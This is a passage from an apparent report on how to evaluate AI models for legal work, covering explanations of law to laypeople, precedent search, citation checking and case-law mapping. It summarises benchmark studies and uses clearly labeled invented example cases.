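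The first criterion is correctness, which includes explaining the right concept. The deposit dispute also involves a penalty, but a statutory one, which the tenant's letter must not invent. A model would confuse the two kinds of penalty if it answered the question about the late fee by describing fines for landlords.

The second is fit to the reader. *Quality Metrics for AI at Justice Tasks*, from a lab at Stanford Law School, lists criteria for answers to the public's legal questions. The lab developed the criteria through interviews with legal experts and members of the public. They include plain language, information specific to the user's jurisdiction and no misstatement of the law. They also include details and exceptions, which can make the language less plain. A sensible compromise is to include an exception only if it could affect the reader. Other criteria, such as providing forms,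 next steps and contact details for legal help, apply to advice, and an explanation can be good without meeting them.

Evaluators can test whether a model suits its explanations to the user by varying who asks. Vals AI's *Immigration Bench*, updated on October 28, 2026, divides 262 expert-written questions on US immigration law among seven personas, or kinds of user. Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest score, 75.44%. Scores for each persona would show whether a model explains the law well to every kind of user or only to some.

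An explanation should also make clear which points of law are unsettled. Telling the reader that "courts disagree" is of little use without explaining what they disagree about or how it affects the reader's case. It is also a mistake to hedge a settled rule so much that it sounds doubtful.

Finally, an explanation shouldn't mislead by simplifying. Every short explanation leaves something out, so the assessor has to tell harmless omissions from harmful ones. "Penalty clauses are illegal" is close to the truth, but a tenant could conclude that the whole lease is void or that no late fee is ever due. The assessor can write two or three cases similar to the reader's, such as one involving a $30 late fee, and check whether someone relying only on the explanation would get them right.

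### How professors compared the answers

*Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers* (Salinas, Frieders and colleagues, 2026), the contract law study led by Julian Nyarko, mostly tests explanation. The researchers invited all 60 professors who had recently taught from one contracts casebook, and 16 professors from 14 law schools took part. Each submitted eight questions of the kind students ask after class. The researchers chose 40 of these, ten in each of four categories.

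| Category | Example | How often two judges agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Recalling a case or code | Why did a court treat a store's second advertisement as an offer, but not its first? | about 68% |
| Recalling a doctrine | Does a counteroffer end the original offer? | about 65% |
| Hypothetical | Can a sponsor withdraw a $10,000 prize when the swimmers are halfway to Alcatraz? | about 65% |
| Policy | Why let the parties fix damages in advance in a liquidated damages clause? | about 77% |

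Each professor then answered ten questions that other people had written. They were asked to spend no more than about three minutes on each answer and, where possible, to do no research. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and NotebookLM answered the same questions. NotebookLM runs largely on Gemini 2.5 Pro but also had access to the casebook. The prompts for both systems set a length of 50 to 108 words per answer, ideally about 90.

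In the last stage, the professors read pairs of answers without knowing who had written them, and chose the one they would rather give a student. They couldn't declare a tie and never judged their own answers. They could flag either answer as harmful to learning. They made 2,918 comparisons, some between the two AI systems.

Judges preferred the models' answers to the professors' in 75.33% of comparisons on average, with 75.92% for Gemini and 74.75% for NotebookLM. Each of the sixteen judges chose the models' answers at least 56% of the time. The models' lead was about the same in all four categories.

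The professors' win rates against the models ranged from 3% to 51%, so the best professor did about as well as the models. Salinas and colleagues fitted a Bradley-Terry model, which adjusts for the opponents each competitor faced. It ranked that professor between Gemini and NotebookLM.

On average, judges flagged 3.53% of the models' answers as harmful and 12.06% of the professors'. They flagged 39.75% of one professor's answers. Without that professor, the professors' average would be about 10%, still nearly three times the models' rate. At the models' rate, a student who asked 28 questions would receive about one harmful answer. The true rate could be higher, because flagging was optional and judges might not notice every error.

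Access to the casebook didn't help NotebookLM, which won only 40% of its comparisons with Gemini, and 42% on questions that the casebook could answer. Salinas and colleagues suggest that Gemini could already answer questions on first-year contract law without the book, or that the irrelevant text in whole chapters made NotebookLM's answers worse. The prompts also differed, since only NotebookLM was instructed not to cite cases outside the book.

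### Style and length

The professors might have preferred the models' answers for their style rather than their legal content. To check this, Salinas and colleagues measured seven features of each answer, such as length, reading ease, confident tone and references to legal authority, and estimated how well differences in these features predicted the professors' choices.

Length had the largest effect. When one answer was longer by one standard deviation (a typical amount of variation, measured here on a logarithmic scale), its odds of winning were about 1.9 times as high. If the two answers were otherwise similar, the longer one would win about 65% of the time. The researchers had tried to match lengths, but they based the target length on professors' answers to their own questions, and the models competed against different answers.

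The features explained part of the models' lead, but the models still won more often than the features predicted, and the difference was largest where the features most favored the professor. Salinas and colleagues conclude that content probably accounts for some of the rest. That is plausible, but software that counts words and phrases can miss much of what makes a text read well. A professor's hurried paragraph and a model's polished one could score similarly on all seven features.

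Answers with shorter words and sentences also did worse, as did those that asked the student more questions and used more of the phrases teachers use to guide a learner. If law professors tend to choose the denser of two answers, they are the wrong people to judge which explanation of a late fee suits a tenant.

### Whether the judges shared a standard

Salinas and colleagues argue that the professors applied a common professional standard, because they agreed more often than the models' win rate alone required. But the test they describe would support this conclusion whatever the judges did. Suppose *K* judges compare the same two answers and *m* of them are in the minority. Under the formulas in the paper, the observed agreement exceeds the required minimum by

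$$\frac{2m(m-1)}{K(K-1)}$$

The excess can never be negative, and it grows as the judges become more divided. With six judges, it is zero if they all choose the same answer and 0.4 if they split three to three.

The judges' agreement is better compared with the rate expected by chance. Gemini won about 76% of its comparisons with professors, and two judges who each chose its answer that often, independently of each other, would agree on 0.76² + 0.24², or about 64%, of pairs. Actual agreement was clearly higher for policy questions, at about 77%, but only 65% to 68% for the other three categories.

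The paper contains better evidence of a shared standard. Judges were more likely to choose a professor's answer over a model's when the other judges had rated that professor highly. This suggests that the judges recognized some of the same strengths, although a shared preference for longer answers could produce the same pattern.

The study also includes too few open questions to show how well models explain unsettled law. The professors who wrote the 40 questions marked 24 as having a clear answer and only ten as unclear, seven because the legal standard is vague and three because there is no clear rule or precedent.

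### Newer models and an automatic judge

The researchers used Meta's Llama-4 Maverick model as an automatic judge so they could include more models without asking for more of the professors' time. They first tested it on 754 pairs of answers that the professors had judged. For each professor, they compared that professor's choices and Maverick's with the majority choice of the other professors. Maverick matched the majority about as often as the most typical professor did.

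It then judged 42,652 comparisons among 11 AI systems. Claude Opus 4.7 came first, ChatGPT 5.4 second and Gemini 2.5 Pro third. Gemini 3.1 Pro, ChatGPT 5 and Claude Opus 4.1 came next and were close to one another. NotebookLM and a commercial tutor ranked well below Gemini 2.5 Pro, even though both run on that model and had access to the casebook. All the systems ranked above the average professor.

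Newer models were usually better, but Gemini 3.1 Pro ranked below its predecessor. Salinas and colleagues suspect that Google stopped tuning its models for teaching.

The validation is stronger evidence for the gap between models and professors than for the order of the models. When a pair compared a professor's answer with a model's, the majority usually chose the model's, so even a judge that always chose the model's would often agree with the majority. The professors also never saw answers by Claude or ChatGPT. Salinas and colleagues acknowledge the known biases of automatic judges and put less trust in the exact order of closely ranked systems.

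### Preference, accuracy and effort

A professor's preference for one answer over another doesn't show that the answer is correct. An earlier study, introduced in TaxProf Blog's *Can AI Hold Office Hours?*, looked at accuracy directly. Four law professors, Ouellette, Motomura, Reinecke and Masur, uploaded a patent law casebook to models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and asked dozens of questions about it. All three companies' models made "significant" legal errors, according to *Inside OpenAI's Plan to Embed ChatGPT Into College Students' Lives* (2025). The answers were incomplete or wrong half the time, according to a brief notice in Leiter Reports' *Can AI hold office hours?* (2025).

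Salinas and colleagues reply that they studied a different question. They measured preference instead of accuracy against a fixed standard, compared the models with professors who had answered the same questions, and used models designed to reason before answering. The subjects also differed, and patent law may be harder for models than first-year contracts. Both results could be true of the same model, because an incomplete answer can still be better than one a professor writes in three minutes. A student who wants to know whether to trust an answer would learn more from the accuracy study, although its models are now old.

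The time limit is a more serious problem for the comparison with people. Writing 90 words in three minutes leaves little time for thought or revision. Some professors may also have tried harder than others, which would help explain why their win rates varied so much. Salinas and colleagues repeated the analysis without the 14 answers (of 153) where the professor had needed to do research or didn't teach the topic, and the result hardly changed. Unfamiliar topics therefore probably don't explain the gap, but haste still might. Giving the same professors 15 minutes per answer would show how much of the gap comes from the time limit. Office hours are often hurried, though, so the comparison is realistic for the use the researchers had in mind.

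Besides the Stanford team, the paper lists 16 coauthors from 14 law schools. These numbers match those of the participants, so the judges were probably also coauthors. They knew the study compared professors with language models, but not the source of each answer. Professors have little obvious reason to favor a machine over their colleagues, so the judges' involvement probably doesn't explain the result. Still, judges with no part in the research would have been better.

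Salinas and colleagues also considered whether the best professors could see flaws in the models' answers that average professors missed. They found no clear sign of this. The professors who wrote the strongest answers chose the models' answers about as often as the others did. With only sixteen judges, however, a modest difference could have gone unnoticed.

Salinas and colleagues acknowledge that none of this measures learning. They propose trials in which randomly chosen students in a course receive help from an AI tutor. They also cite research in which people who read AI summaries remembered slightly less than people who searched the web. But they doubt that web search is a fair comparison for legal questions, since it rarely leads a beginner to a well-reasoned answer. Nyarko says in Stanford Law School's *AI Outperforms Law Professors in Stanford Law Study* that the team isn't advocating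 "wholesale adoption" of AI tutors, but that the data gives little support to blanket skepticism.

Testing whether readers understand a short explanation is simpler than running a trial across a course. An evaluator could give one explanation of penalty clauses to 100 tenants and a different one to another 100, then ask both groups about a fee that neither text mentions. If 75% of one group and 60% of the other answered correctly, the difference would be 15 points, with a 95% margin of error of about 13 points. A test of this size could detect a large difference but not a small one. Asking about several fees would make the result depend less on one example.

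### Explaining the law and finding help

Vals AI and NextLadder Ventures evaluated 23 models on helping people who are more like the tenant. Legal-aid experts helped develop 504 scenarios about civil problems under the laws of six US states, and the published results use half of the scenarios. GPT-5 simulated the person seeking help. The models could search the web and ask follow-up questions, and an automated grader scored each conversation against criteria written by experts.

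EconoTimes reports that the models met 78% to 87% of the criteria for explaining legal concepts, but only 30% to 50% when they had to identify a particular service, such as a local legal-aid group or a court's self-help center. The two sets of criteria may differ in difficulty, so the ranges aren't strictly comparable, but the answers also point to a weakness in identifying services. For 21 of the 23 systems, at least 70% of final responses included a national legal directory, which leaves users to find the program that serves their area.

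A model can explain penalty clauses from rules that appear in thousands of documents. To refer someone, it has to find an office that handles their kind of case in their county and is taking clients. The models had web search, so lack of access to this information can't fully explain why they gave a directory instead. They may have done so because a directory is a safe answer wherever the person lives.

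Qwen 3.8 Max came first overall with 76.37%, followed by Claude Sonnet 5.5 with 74.94% and Wonder Full with 74.68%. Vals AI considers these gaps within the margin of error. None of the 23 models reached the 80% that Vals AI set for a dependable first contact. According to Vals AI's *Qwen 3.8 Max* results page, the model ranks first on no other benchmark, so a general ranking would have been a poor guide to this kind of work. NextLadder Ventures invested in Vals AI's August 2026 funding round, according to Sacra's *Vals AI*, so it has a stake in the testing company but no obvious interest in which model wins.

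The evaluation scored the models' written answers but didn't track whether anyone went on to get help from a lawyer. EconoTimes cites a 2022 study by the Legal Services Corporation in which legal-aid organizations turned away 49% of requests for lack of resources. A tenant with a clear explanation and the right phone number could therefore still be unable to find someone with time to take the case.

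## Searching for precedents

In a precedent search, the user has a legal point and wants decisions to cite for it. For example, the tenant's lawyer plans to argue that a landlord who sends the list of deductions late can't deduct anything, and needs cases in which courts have held this. An accurate essay on deposit law would be little help if it named no case the lawyer could cite. Grouping the decisions on both sides into lines of authority is a separate task, case-law mapping.

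The most useful format is a short ranked list with the strongest authority at the top. Each entry gives the citation, court, date, holding, relevance to the client's facts and current status. The lawyer's list could begin like this, with invented cases:

| Decision | Holding | Relevance to the tenant | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Price v. Dunmore*, 112 App. 340 (state appeals court, 2004) | A landlord who sent the list two months late had to return the whole deposit | Binds the state's trial courts, but the delay was much longer than 11 days | Good law |
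| *Avery v. Holt*, 87 Rep. 15 (neighboring state's supreme court, 2016) | A landlord who sent the list nine days late could not deduct anything | Very similar facts and a similar statute, but only persuasive | Good law |

*Avery* is closer on the facts, but *Price* ranks higher because it is binding.

### Checking the list

An assessor can check such a list in five steps:

1. Does the case exist? The name, court, date and citation should all match a decision in a database.
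2. Does it say what the answer claims? The point must be the court's holding, and not one party's argument or a passing remark.
3. Is it still good law? A higher court may have reversed the decision, a later court may have overruled it, or the legislature may have changed the statute.
4. Does it bind this court? A persuasive decision can stay on the list if the answer labels it as persuasive.
5. Is anything important missing? The lawyer also needs to know about a binding decision against the tenant, because the landlord's lawyer will cite it.

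Assessors save work by confirming that the cases a model cites exist before reading them. Checking for cases the model missed takes the most effort because assessors have to do their own search.

Checking a case's status doesn't always show whether the point it is cited for is still good law. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2024) describes an answer about abortion law from Lexis+ AI, a commercial research tool. The answer relied on the "undue burden" test from *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, which the US Supreme Court had overruled in 2022, but it cited a different case that described *Casey*. No court had overturned that case, and LexisNexis's citation checker showed a positive symbol beside it.

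### Invented cases and misused cases

A real case cited for something it doesn't support is harder to detect than an invented one, because someone has to read the real case. *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) cites a public database that in October 2026 listed 2,203 court matters involving AI hallucinations. In 933 of them (42%), someone had cited a real authority for a proposition it did not support. The true share may be higher, since courts are more likely to notice a case that doesn't exist.

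Magesh and colleagues assess separately whether a statement is correct and whether its citation supports it. The statement "The Constitution protects a right to same-sex marriage" is correct. It is grounded if it cites *Obergefell v. Hodges*, which established the right, ungrounded if it cites nothing, and misgrounded if it cites *Miranda v. Arizona*, a case about police questioning. An evaluator who checks only correctness would give all three versions full marks, although a lawyer could use only the one that cites *Obergefell*.

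Models without a search tool are very poor at producing citations. *LegalCiteBench* (Chen, Yin and Zhou, 2026) tested 21 models on legal questions drawn from real US opinions, asking for the authorities the court had cited. No model scored above 7 out of 100. These scores overstate how often the models invented cases, because a real and relevant case counted as wrong if the court had not cited it. Telling the models to admit uncertainty reduced confident fabrication but did not produce more correct citations. The models did much better, scoring about 40 to 96, when they had to check a citation or case supplied in the question. The tasks use different scoring rules, but the gap is large enough to suggest that checking is easier than recalling.

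### Recall at *k* and the unknown total

Once an assessor has confirmed that the cases are real, the usual measure of coverage is recall at *k*, the share of all relevant decisions that appear in the first *k* results:

$$\text{Recall at } k = \frac{\text{relevant decisions in the first } k \text{ results}}{\text{all relevant decisions}}$$

Suppose five relevant decisions exist on late lists. A model returns ten cases, of which four are relevant, five are real but irrelevant, and one is invented. Recall at 10 is 4/5, or 80%, but the list fails because a lawyer who cited the invented case could face sanctions. An invented case affects recall and precision no more than a real but irrelevant one does. Evaluators should therefore check for invented cases first, fail any list that contains one, and calculate recall separately. They should also check which relevant decision is missing, since it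 could be the only one that binds the court.

In practice, nobody knows how many relevant decisions exist. No one can read every decision in a large database, and a court may discuss the point in unexpected words, such as "forfeiture of the deposit". Relevance is a matter of degree, and lawyers could disagree about whether to count a case on late notices under a car-leasing statute. Lawyers also stop searching once they have enough to make the argument.

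Some tests avoid the problem by treating the citations in a real document as the full set, as *BRIEFME* does in its task of supplying a citation missing from a brief. This takes little work, but it penalizes a model for finding a good case that the writer left out.

A better method is to pool relevance judgments. The evaluator collects the top results from several systems and from human searches, removes duplicates, and has experts judge each case without knowing which search found it. Every case they judge relevant is added to the reference set. In the example, suppose the experts find three more relevant decisions, including one of the five on the model's list that had seemed irrelevant. The model has now found five of eight relevant decisions, so its recall falls from 80% to 62.5% although its list hasn't changed.

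For the Canadian test *CanLegalRAGBench*, Zhao, Taranukhin and colleagues (2026) used a language model to write 532 questions based on real decisions, and had law students and a paralegal answer them. For 30 of the questions, experts then judged the cases that four search systems had retrieved and added the relevant ones to the reference set. Recall fell for most systems, while a measure of how near the top relevant cases appeared rose substantially. The order of the systems hardly changed, so an incomplete reference set may be good enough for ranking systems but not for estimating what share of the relevant cases each one finds.

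Pooling also takes a lot of expert time. Judging the results of three search methods took the experts over an hour per question, whereas answering a batch of eight related questions had taken only two to three hours. A pooled set still omits any case that none of the searches found.

In the full Canadian test, the best system found 45.6% of the reference cases in its first 10 results and 63.1% in its first 25. A standard keyword search found 19.3% in its first 10. The systems often retrieved cases on the right topic that didn't address the legal issue. For a question about an ex-partner who kept entering the user's home, two of them retrieved a case about police entering a murder suspect's home. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their evaluation largely ignored whether a decision was still current and how much authority its court had.

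Recall depends heavily on the size of the collection. In *Section-Weighted Hybrid Approach for Legal Case Retrieval*, Arulanandam and de Silva (2026) report that keyword search had a recall at 10 of 39% in a set of 1,500 Canadian cases and about 18% in a set of 7,348. The queries also differed, but the drop suggests that results from a small collection may not hold for a commercial database.

### Commercial research tools in 2024

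*Hallucination-Free?* is now mainly of historical interest, but its design is still a good model. At the time, companies were advertising research tools that retrieved documents before answering, and some promised citations free of hallucinations. Magesh and colleagues wrote or collected 202 questions and registered them publicly before the evaluation, so they couldn't pick questions after seeing which ones the tools got wrong. Eighty were general research questions, 70 concerned particular jurisdictions or changes in the law, 22 contained a false premise, and 30 asked for simple facts about cases.

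The researchers scored the answers by hand. They counted an answer as hallucinated if it contained a false statement or wrongly claimed that a source supported a statement. A fourth scorer rescored 48 answers without seeing the original labels and matched them on 85.4% of the answers (kappa 0.77).

Lexis+ AI answered 65% of the questions accurately and hallucinated on about 17%. Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research was accurate on 42% and hallucinated on 33%. Thomson Reuters' Ask Practical Law AI hallucinated about as often as Lexis+ AI, but 62% of its answers were incomplete, partly because it could search only the company's practice guides. All three hallucinated less often than GPT-4, which had no search tool.

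Many of the errors involved real cases. Westlaw's tool gave the opposite of the Supreme Court's holding in *Robers v. United States*. It also stated that Nebraska's supreme court had reversed a US Supreme Court decision on federal law, which a state court cannot do. Sometimes it repeated a rule from an overruled case without citing the case, so a lawyer checking the citations would have found nothing wrong.

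Westlaw's error rate was higher partly because its answers were longer. They averaged 350 words, compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI, and a longer answer has more statements that can be false. Partly correct answers also counted as correct in the accuracy figures, so an answer could be rated accurate even if it left out the leading case.

### The Vals study of October 2025

Vals AI collected 200 questions on US law, with reference answers, from law firms. It compared three legal research products (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage) with ChatGPT and with lawyers from one US firm. The lawyers had two weeks and could use any resource except generative AI. At least two lawyers or law librarians scored each response without knowing its source.

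| Criterion | Weight | What earns full marks |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 50% | Correct law, with no errors and only minor omissions |
| Authoritativeness | 40% | The reference answer's sources, with any extra sources relevant and valid |
| Appropriateness | 10% | A clear response, ready to share with a colleague or client |

The four products scored between 74% and 78%, and the lawyers scored 69%. The legal products and ChatGPT were equally accurate, averaging 80%, but the legal products scored six points higher on authoritativeness. ChatGPT did better on sources only when a question needed very recent information, probably because it searched the open web.

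The lawyers outperformed the products on four of the ten question types. Vals AI attributes this to the need to understand context, make complex comparisons of several jurisdictions or use judgment to synthesize information. One question asked about a "sponsor" who sells through an unlicensed broker in California. The lawyers recognized these as securities law terms and scored 100%. The products scored between 3% and 80%, and some treated it as a real estate question.

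According to the report, the products beat the lawyers on 75% of the questions by an average of 31 points and lost on the rest by an average of 9. Those margins would imply an overall lead of about 21 points, but the actual lead was 5 to 9 points. The larger margins may come from comparing the lawyers with the best product on each question, so the overall scores are a better guide.

The scoring was also lenient toward bad citations. A response with some of the right sources and some that don't support the answer earned one point out of three for authoritativeness. If it was otherwise perfect, it would score about 73% (50 + 13.3 + 10), which is more than the lawyers' average, even though it could fail the five checks.

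The study is only indirect evidence about precedent search. None of its questions involved finding sources for a particular argument, which is what the tenant's lawyer wants. Each question also specified which body of law to search, so the study did not test whether the products could identify it.

### Models with search tools in 2026

Vals AI's Legal Research Bench is stricter because its scoring is all-or-nothing. An answer must cover every required element, and every link it cites must be valid and lead to the authority claimed. The models can search the web and CourtListener, a free database of court opinions. In Vals AI's October 2026 paper on the benchmark, 13 models answered 413 questions. Claude Opus 4.8 did best, answering 42.9% fully correctly with these tools and 8.7% without them.

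In 4.3% of all runs, the answer met every legal criterion and failed only the source check. Another 27.2% of runs passed, so about one in seven otherwise complete answers failed because of a source. Some of these failures may have come from faulty links rather than invented cases. The check also can't detect every misused case, because a link can lead to the right decision even if the decision doesn't support the point.

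The models passed 29.0% of the questions on whether a precedent was still valid, close to their overall rate. The estimate is rough because there were only 42 such questions, but the models no longer seem especially weak on overruled cases.

By November 5, 2026, the best score had risen to 55.77%, set by Gemini 4 Carbon on a subset of 208 questions. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 43.75% on the same subset. More searching doesn't reliably bring better answers. Muse Spark 1.3 Max scored 55.29% at an average of $0.59 and about five minutes per question, while Gemini 4 Carbon took 52 minutes and cost $8.74. Scores in the Vals AI results also vary by field of law, with an average across all models of 48.8% for health law and 15.9% for family law.

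*LexAgentHallu* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) found a much higher error rate in Chinese law. It tested 18 combinations of models and search software on 3,414 tasks, and even the best, which used Gemini 3.1 Pro, made at least one error in 89.0% of runs. The test covers 27 kinds of error, including invented sources, misapplied real sources and confusion about which source ranks higher. It counts errors in the model's working as well as in the final answer, so some would never reach a user.

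The tasks were also unusually hard. For questions with fixed answers, Zhou and colleagues kept only those that six other models had failed on all four attempts. The 89.0% is therefore not an everyday error rate and isn't comparable with the 17% to 33% from 2024. On average, 68% of the runs that reached the right answer still contained an error of substantive law. A lawyer who adopts the reasoning along with the conclusion could repeat that error in court.

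### When no case supports the point

Sometimes there is no precedent to cite. If no court in the tenant's state has ruled on a delay as short as 11 days, a good answer states this and offers the nearest decisions, labeled as such. A test in which every task has a supporting case can't show whether a model would do this.

Demir added the option "none of these" to CaseHOLD, the multiple-choice test on holdings, and replaced the correct holding with a similar one from another case in 1,670 of the 5,314 questions. Six language models still chose one of the wrong holdings in 38% to 86% of those 1,670 questions. Most of the models were small or inexpensive, and they ran on low reasoning settings where they had them. None could look up the case.

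A second model can reduce these errors. When Demir accepted an answer from Gemini 3.8 Flash only if another model chose the same option, wrong citations fell from 18.4% to 9.4% of questions, while the share of questions sent to a person unnecessarily rose from 3.0% to 12.7%. That is about one unnecessary review for each wrong citation avoided, which is worthwhile for a lawyer because looking up another case is much better than having to explain a false citation to a judge.

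## Mapping the case law on a question

A map of the case law on a legal question shows which positions courts have taken, which courts hold each one, how the positions have changed, and which prevails now. The tenant's lawyer might want a map before deciding whether to sue, and might not want a list of cases to cite until afterwards.

A precedent search can succeed with one good binding case, but a map of the case law can mislead if it leaves decisions out. For example, if a map included five accurately described decisions in favor of tenants but omitted those in favor of landlords, it could make the tenants' position look stronger or less contested than it is. The five decisions would still be useful to cite.

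### What a map contains

The answer should group the decisions by position, name a leading case for each, and give dates so the reader can see how the law changed. For this example, suppose the courts of the tenant's state have decided 12 cases on late lists of deductions, including *Price v. Dunmore*. All 12 are invented.

| Position | Decisions | Leading case | Standing today |
|---|---|---|---|
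| A landlord who sends the list late can't deduct anything | 5 (1994–2011) | *Price v. Dunmore* (appeals court, 2004) | Applies only to long or harmful delays |
| The landlord can deduct, but must pay for any loss the delay caused | 4 (1989–2013) | *Lowell v. Crane* (appeals court, 1998) | Overruled by *Marsh* |
| The landlord can deduct only if the delay was short and harmless | 3 (2021–2025) | *Marsh v. Ellery* (state supreme court, 2022) | Controls |

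The lawyer also needs a statement of the present position, how certain it is, and what the search covered:

> *Marsh* settled the rule, but no court has defined "short delay." The longest delay a court has excused is 10 days, so a court would probably excuse 11 days too, unless the delay harmed the tenant. This map covers only published decisions of the state's appeals courts and supreme court up to November 30, 2026.

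A map should also separate real conflicts between decisions from apparent ones. If one court punished a two-month delay and another excused a ten-day delay, they may have applied the same rule to different facts. In that case, a model would be wrong to report the decisions as a split.

### A map without the newest line

Suppose a model finds the nine older decisions and places them all correctly, but misses the three newest.

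| Criterion | What the assessor checks | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | How many decisions and positions the map includes | 9 of 12 decisions (75%), two of three lines |
| Grouping | Whether each decision is in the right line | All 9 correct |
| Later treatment | Whether later courts followed, distinguished or overruled each decision | Presents *Lowell* as good law and *Price* as unrestricted |
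| Weighting | Whether binding and current decisions count for more than numerous ones | Reports a 5–4 split between appeals court decisions |
| Disclosure | Whether the map states its dates, courts and sources | Gives no cutoff date |

The map does reasonably well on the first two criteria, but it misstates the current law. A lawyer who relied on it might tell the tenant that most decisions favor returning the whole deposit, even though the state's supreme court has adopted a rule that would probably let this landlord keep the right to deduct.

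Suppose a second model finds only seven decisions, but they come from all three lines and include *Marsh*. It covers 58% of the decisions and gets the current law right, so its map is more useful than the first model's. Evaluators should therefore report coverage of decisions and coverage of positions separately, and treat a wrong statement of the current law as a disqualifying error.

### Building the reference map

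Two experts should agree on the question, the courts and the cutoff date, and then work separately. They can start with a recent decision and follow its citations back to older ones. Colombian law students learn this method and call the result a *línea jurisprudencial*, a line of case law. But a court may not cite decisions it would rather ignore, so the experts should also search by keyword and look for later decisions that cite each case they find.

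Citators, such as Shepard's and KeyCite, are commercial services whose editors record how later courts have treated a decision. They are useful, but *Validate Your Authority* (Demir and Canbaz, 2026) cites two studies in which the major citators missed or mislabeled a substantial share of negative treatments, so the experts should read the later opinions themselves.

Even a large team of experts can miss relevant law. Attorneys at the US Department of Labor spend over six months each year comparing the states' unemployment insurance laws. *Benchmarking Legal RAG* (Afane, Hariri and colleagues, 2026) used the attorneys' work to test three research tools on 1,647 yes-or-no questions, building on a benchmark from *AI for Statutory Simplification* (2025). One tool, STARA, seemed to have reported 181 provisions that did not exist. When the researchers checked, 135 of them were real and the attorneys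 had missed them. Correcting the answer key raised STARA's accuracy from 83% to 92%.

For every system, an assessor should therefore check any decision the model adds to the experts' map before counting it as an error. Afane and colleagues, some of whom had helped develop STARA, made the full correction only for STARA. For the two commercial tools, they checked the extra findings on only three questions. Three of Lexis+ AI's eight extra findings were real, as were five of Westlaw AI's 47. So STARA's corrected 92% is not comparable with the commercial tools' uncorrected scores of 64% and 58%.

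### When the experts' maps differ

Two good maps can look quite different because one expert draws finer distinctions. Suppose the second expert splits the five decisions in the *Price* line into three about dishonest landlords and two about careless ones. The evaluator can check, for every pair of decisions, whether the two are in the same line on both maps or in different lines on both. Twelve decisions make 66 pairs, and these experts differ on only 3 × 2 = 6 of them, so they agree on 91% (kappa 0.76).

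The right response depends on why the maps differ:

- If one expert missed a decision, the evaluator adds it to the reference.
- If one expert split a line that the other kept whole, either version should earn full marks, unless the distinction affects the client.
- If the experts read a holding differently and each can point to a passage in support, the evaluator marks the decision as contested and accepts either placement.
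- If they disagree about which position prevails, the best answer tells the lawyer that the point is uncertain, and a confident answer either way should lose marks.

### Surveys of state law

No published test appears to compare a model's attempt at a complete map of the case law on a question with a map made by experts. The nearest evidence comes from related tasks, such as the survey of unemployment laws, which covers statutes instead of decisions.

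Of the two commercial tools in that survey, Westlaw AI reported too many provisions and Lexis+ AI too few. Westlaw AI found 91% of the provisions in the attorneys' reference, but only half of those it reported were in that reference. Lexis+ AI found only 29%, though 69% of those it reported were correct. One question was which states offer an alternative way to calculate eligibility for people with too few recent wages. The attorneys listed 38 states, Westlaw AI 49 and Lexis+ AI 19. A lawyer using either tool's list would have to redo much of the research.

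When the researchers asked Lexis+ AI about three states at a time instead of all fifty, 12 of its 24 answers changed, and its accuracy rose from 66% to 83%. The sample is small, but the result suggests that a system may map case law better by searching one court or state at a time. Vals AI's October 2025 report also cited difficulty comparing jurisdictions as one reason lawyers beat the research products in some areas.

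Some of STARA's remaining errors concerned rules that had expired but were still in the code. For example, Michigan's code contains a method of calculating benefits that applies only to benefit years beginning before October 2000. A yes-or-no question about whether Michigan uses this method is ambiguous unless it gives a date. A map can include the old rule as long as it presents the rule as history.

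Mapping case law is probably harder than this survey. A state's statutes are in a code that a system can search from beginning to end, and the survey specified which provisions the tools should look for. When mapping case law, the model has to identify the positions itself.

### How later courts treated a decision

To place a decision correctly, a model must recognize how later courts used it. A court distinguishes an earlier decision when it finds the facts different enough that the earlier rule doesn't apply. *Towards Explainability in Legal Outcome Prediction Models* (2024) counts a cited case as applied if both cases had the same outcome, and as distinguished if the outcomes differed. This shortcut is practical for a large dataset but unreliable for mapping case law. Suppose the landlord won in *Marsh* because the delay was harmless. A later court could apply the same rule and find for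 a tenant whom the delay had harmed, and the shortcut would wrongly label *Marsh* as distinguished.

Demir and Canbaz tested four models on 239 real examples of a US decision discussing an earlier one. Gemini 2.5 Flash did best with five broad categories, choosing an acceptable one 79.1% of the time. GPT-5-mini did best with 16 narrower labels, at 67.7%. These figures are less impressive than they look, because always answering "limited or distinguished" would have been right for 156 of the 239 examples, or 65%.

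The results for particular categories are more useful for mapping case law. Gemini 2.5 Flash recognized 70% of the 30 cases in which the earlier decision was no longer valid, so it missed nine. It recognized 12 of the 16 cases in which the later court noted a conflict between authorities, but only about a third of the conflicts it reported were real. A map made with this model could therefore show some invalid precedents as good law and include a number of conflicts that don't exist.

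In *Kail v. Heckler*, the model wrongly concluded that the later court had narrowed the precedent, when the court was only correcting a party's exaggerated reading of it. Other disagreements with the reference labels were reasonable. For example, a court had refused to follow *In re Matthews* because its rule led to unfair results. The reference label was "not followed", but the model's answer, "criticized or questioned", was also defensible.

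Demir and Canbaz also score errors by severity, using categories numbered from 1 for a neutral citation to 5 for an invalidated decision. Mistaking an invalidated case for a neutral citation carries a four-point penalty, and confusing two neighboring categories carries a one-point penalty. This is a good idea, but the scale needs changing for maps. "Conflict noted" is next to "limited or distinguished", so a model can lose only one point for missing a conflict, even when the lawyer has asked whether the courts are in conflict.

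The test is probably easier than real mapping in some ways. Every example came from a list of citations that commercial services had already flagged as negative, and the researchers left out examples on which experts might reasonably disagree. *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) also found that models had particular difficulty with authorities that later cases had distinguished or criticized, though its samples were very small.

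Models can miss an overruling even when the court announces it. Zhang, Savelka and Ashley (2025), in *Do LLMs Truly "Understand" When a Precedent Is Overruled?*, gave five models the full text of US Supreme Court opinions that explicitly overruled earlier decisions, and asked them to name the overruled decisions. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 73% of the 236 questions correctly and GPT-5 answered 71%. A correct answer had to name every overruled decision, and models often named only one. For example, *Payne v. Tennessee* overruled two decisions on evidence in death penalty cases, and one answer named only the later decision.

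GPT-5 did much worse on old opinions. It was correct on 82% of those from 1954 onwards but only 35% of those from before 1882, although the older group had just 17 opinions. A model with this weakness would be most likely to make mistakes in the early part of a timeline. Both studies used models from 2025, so today's best models may well do better.

### Search that ignores dates

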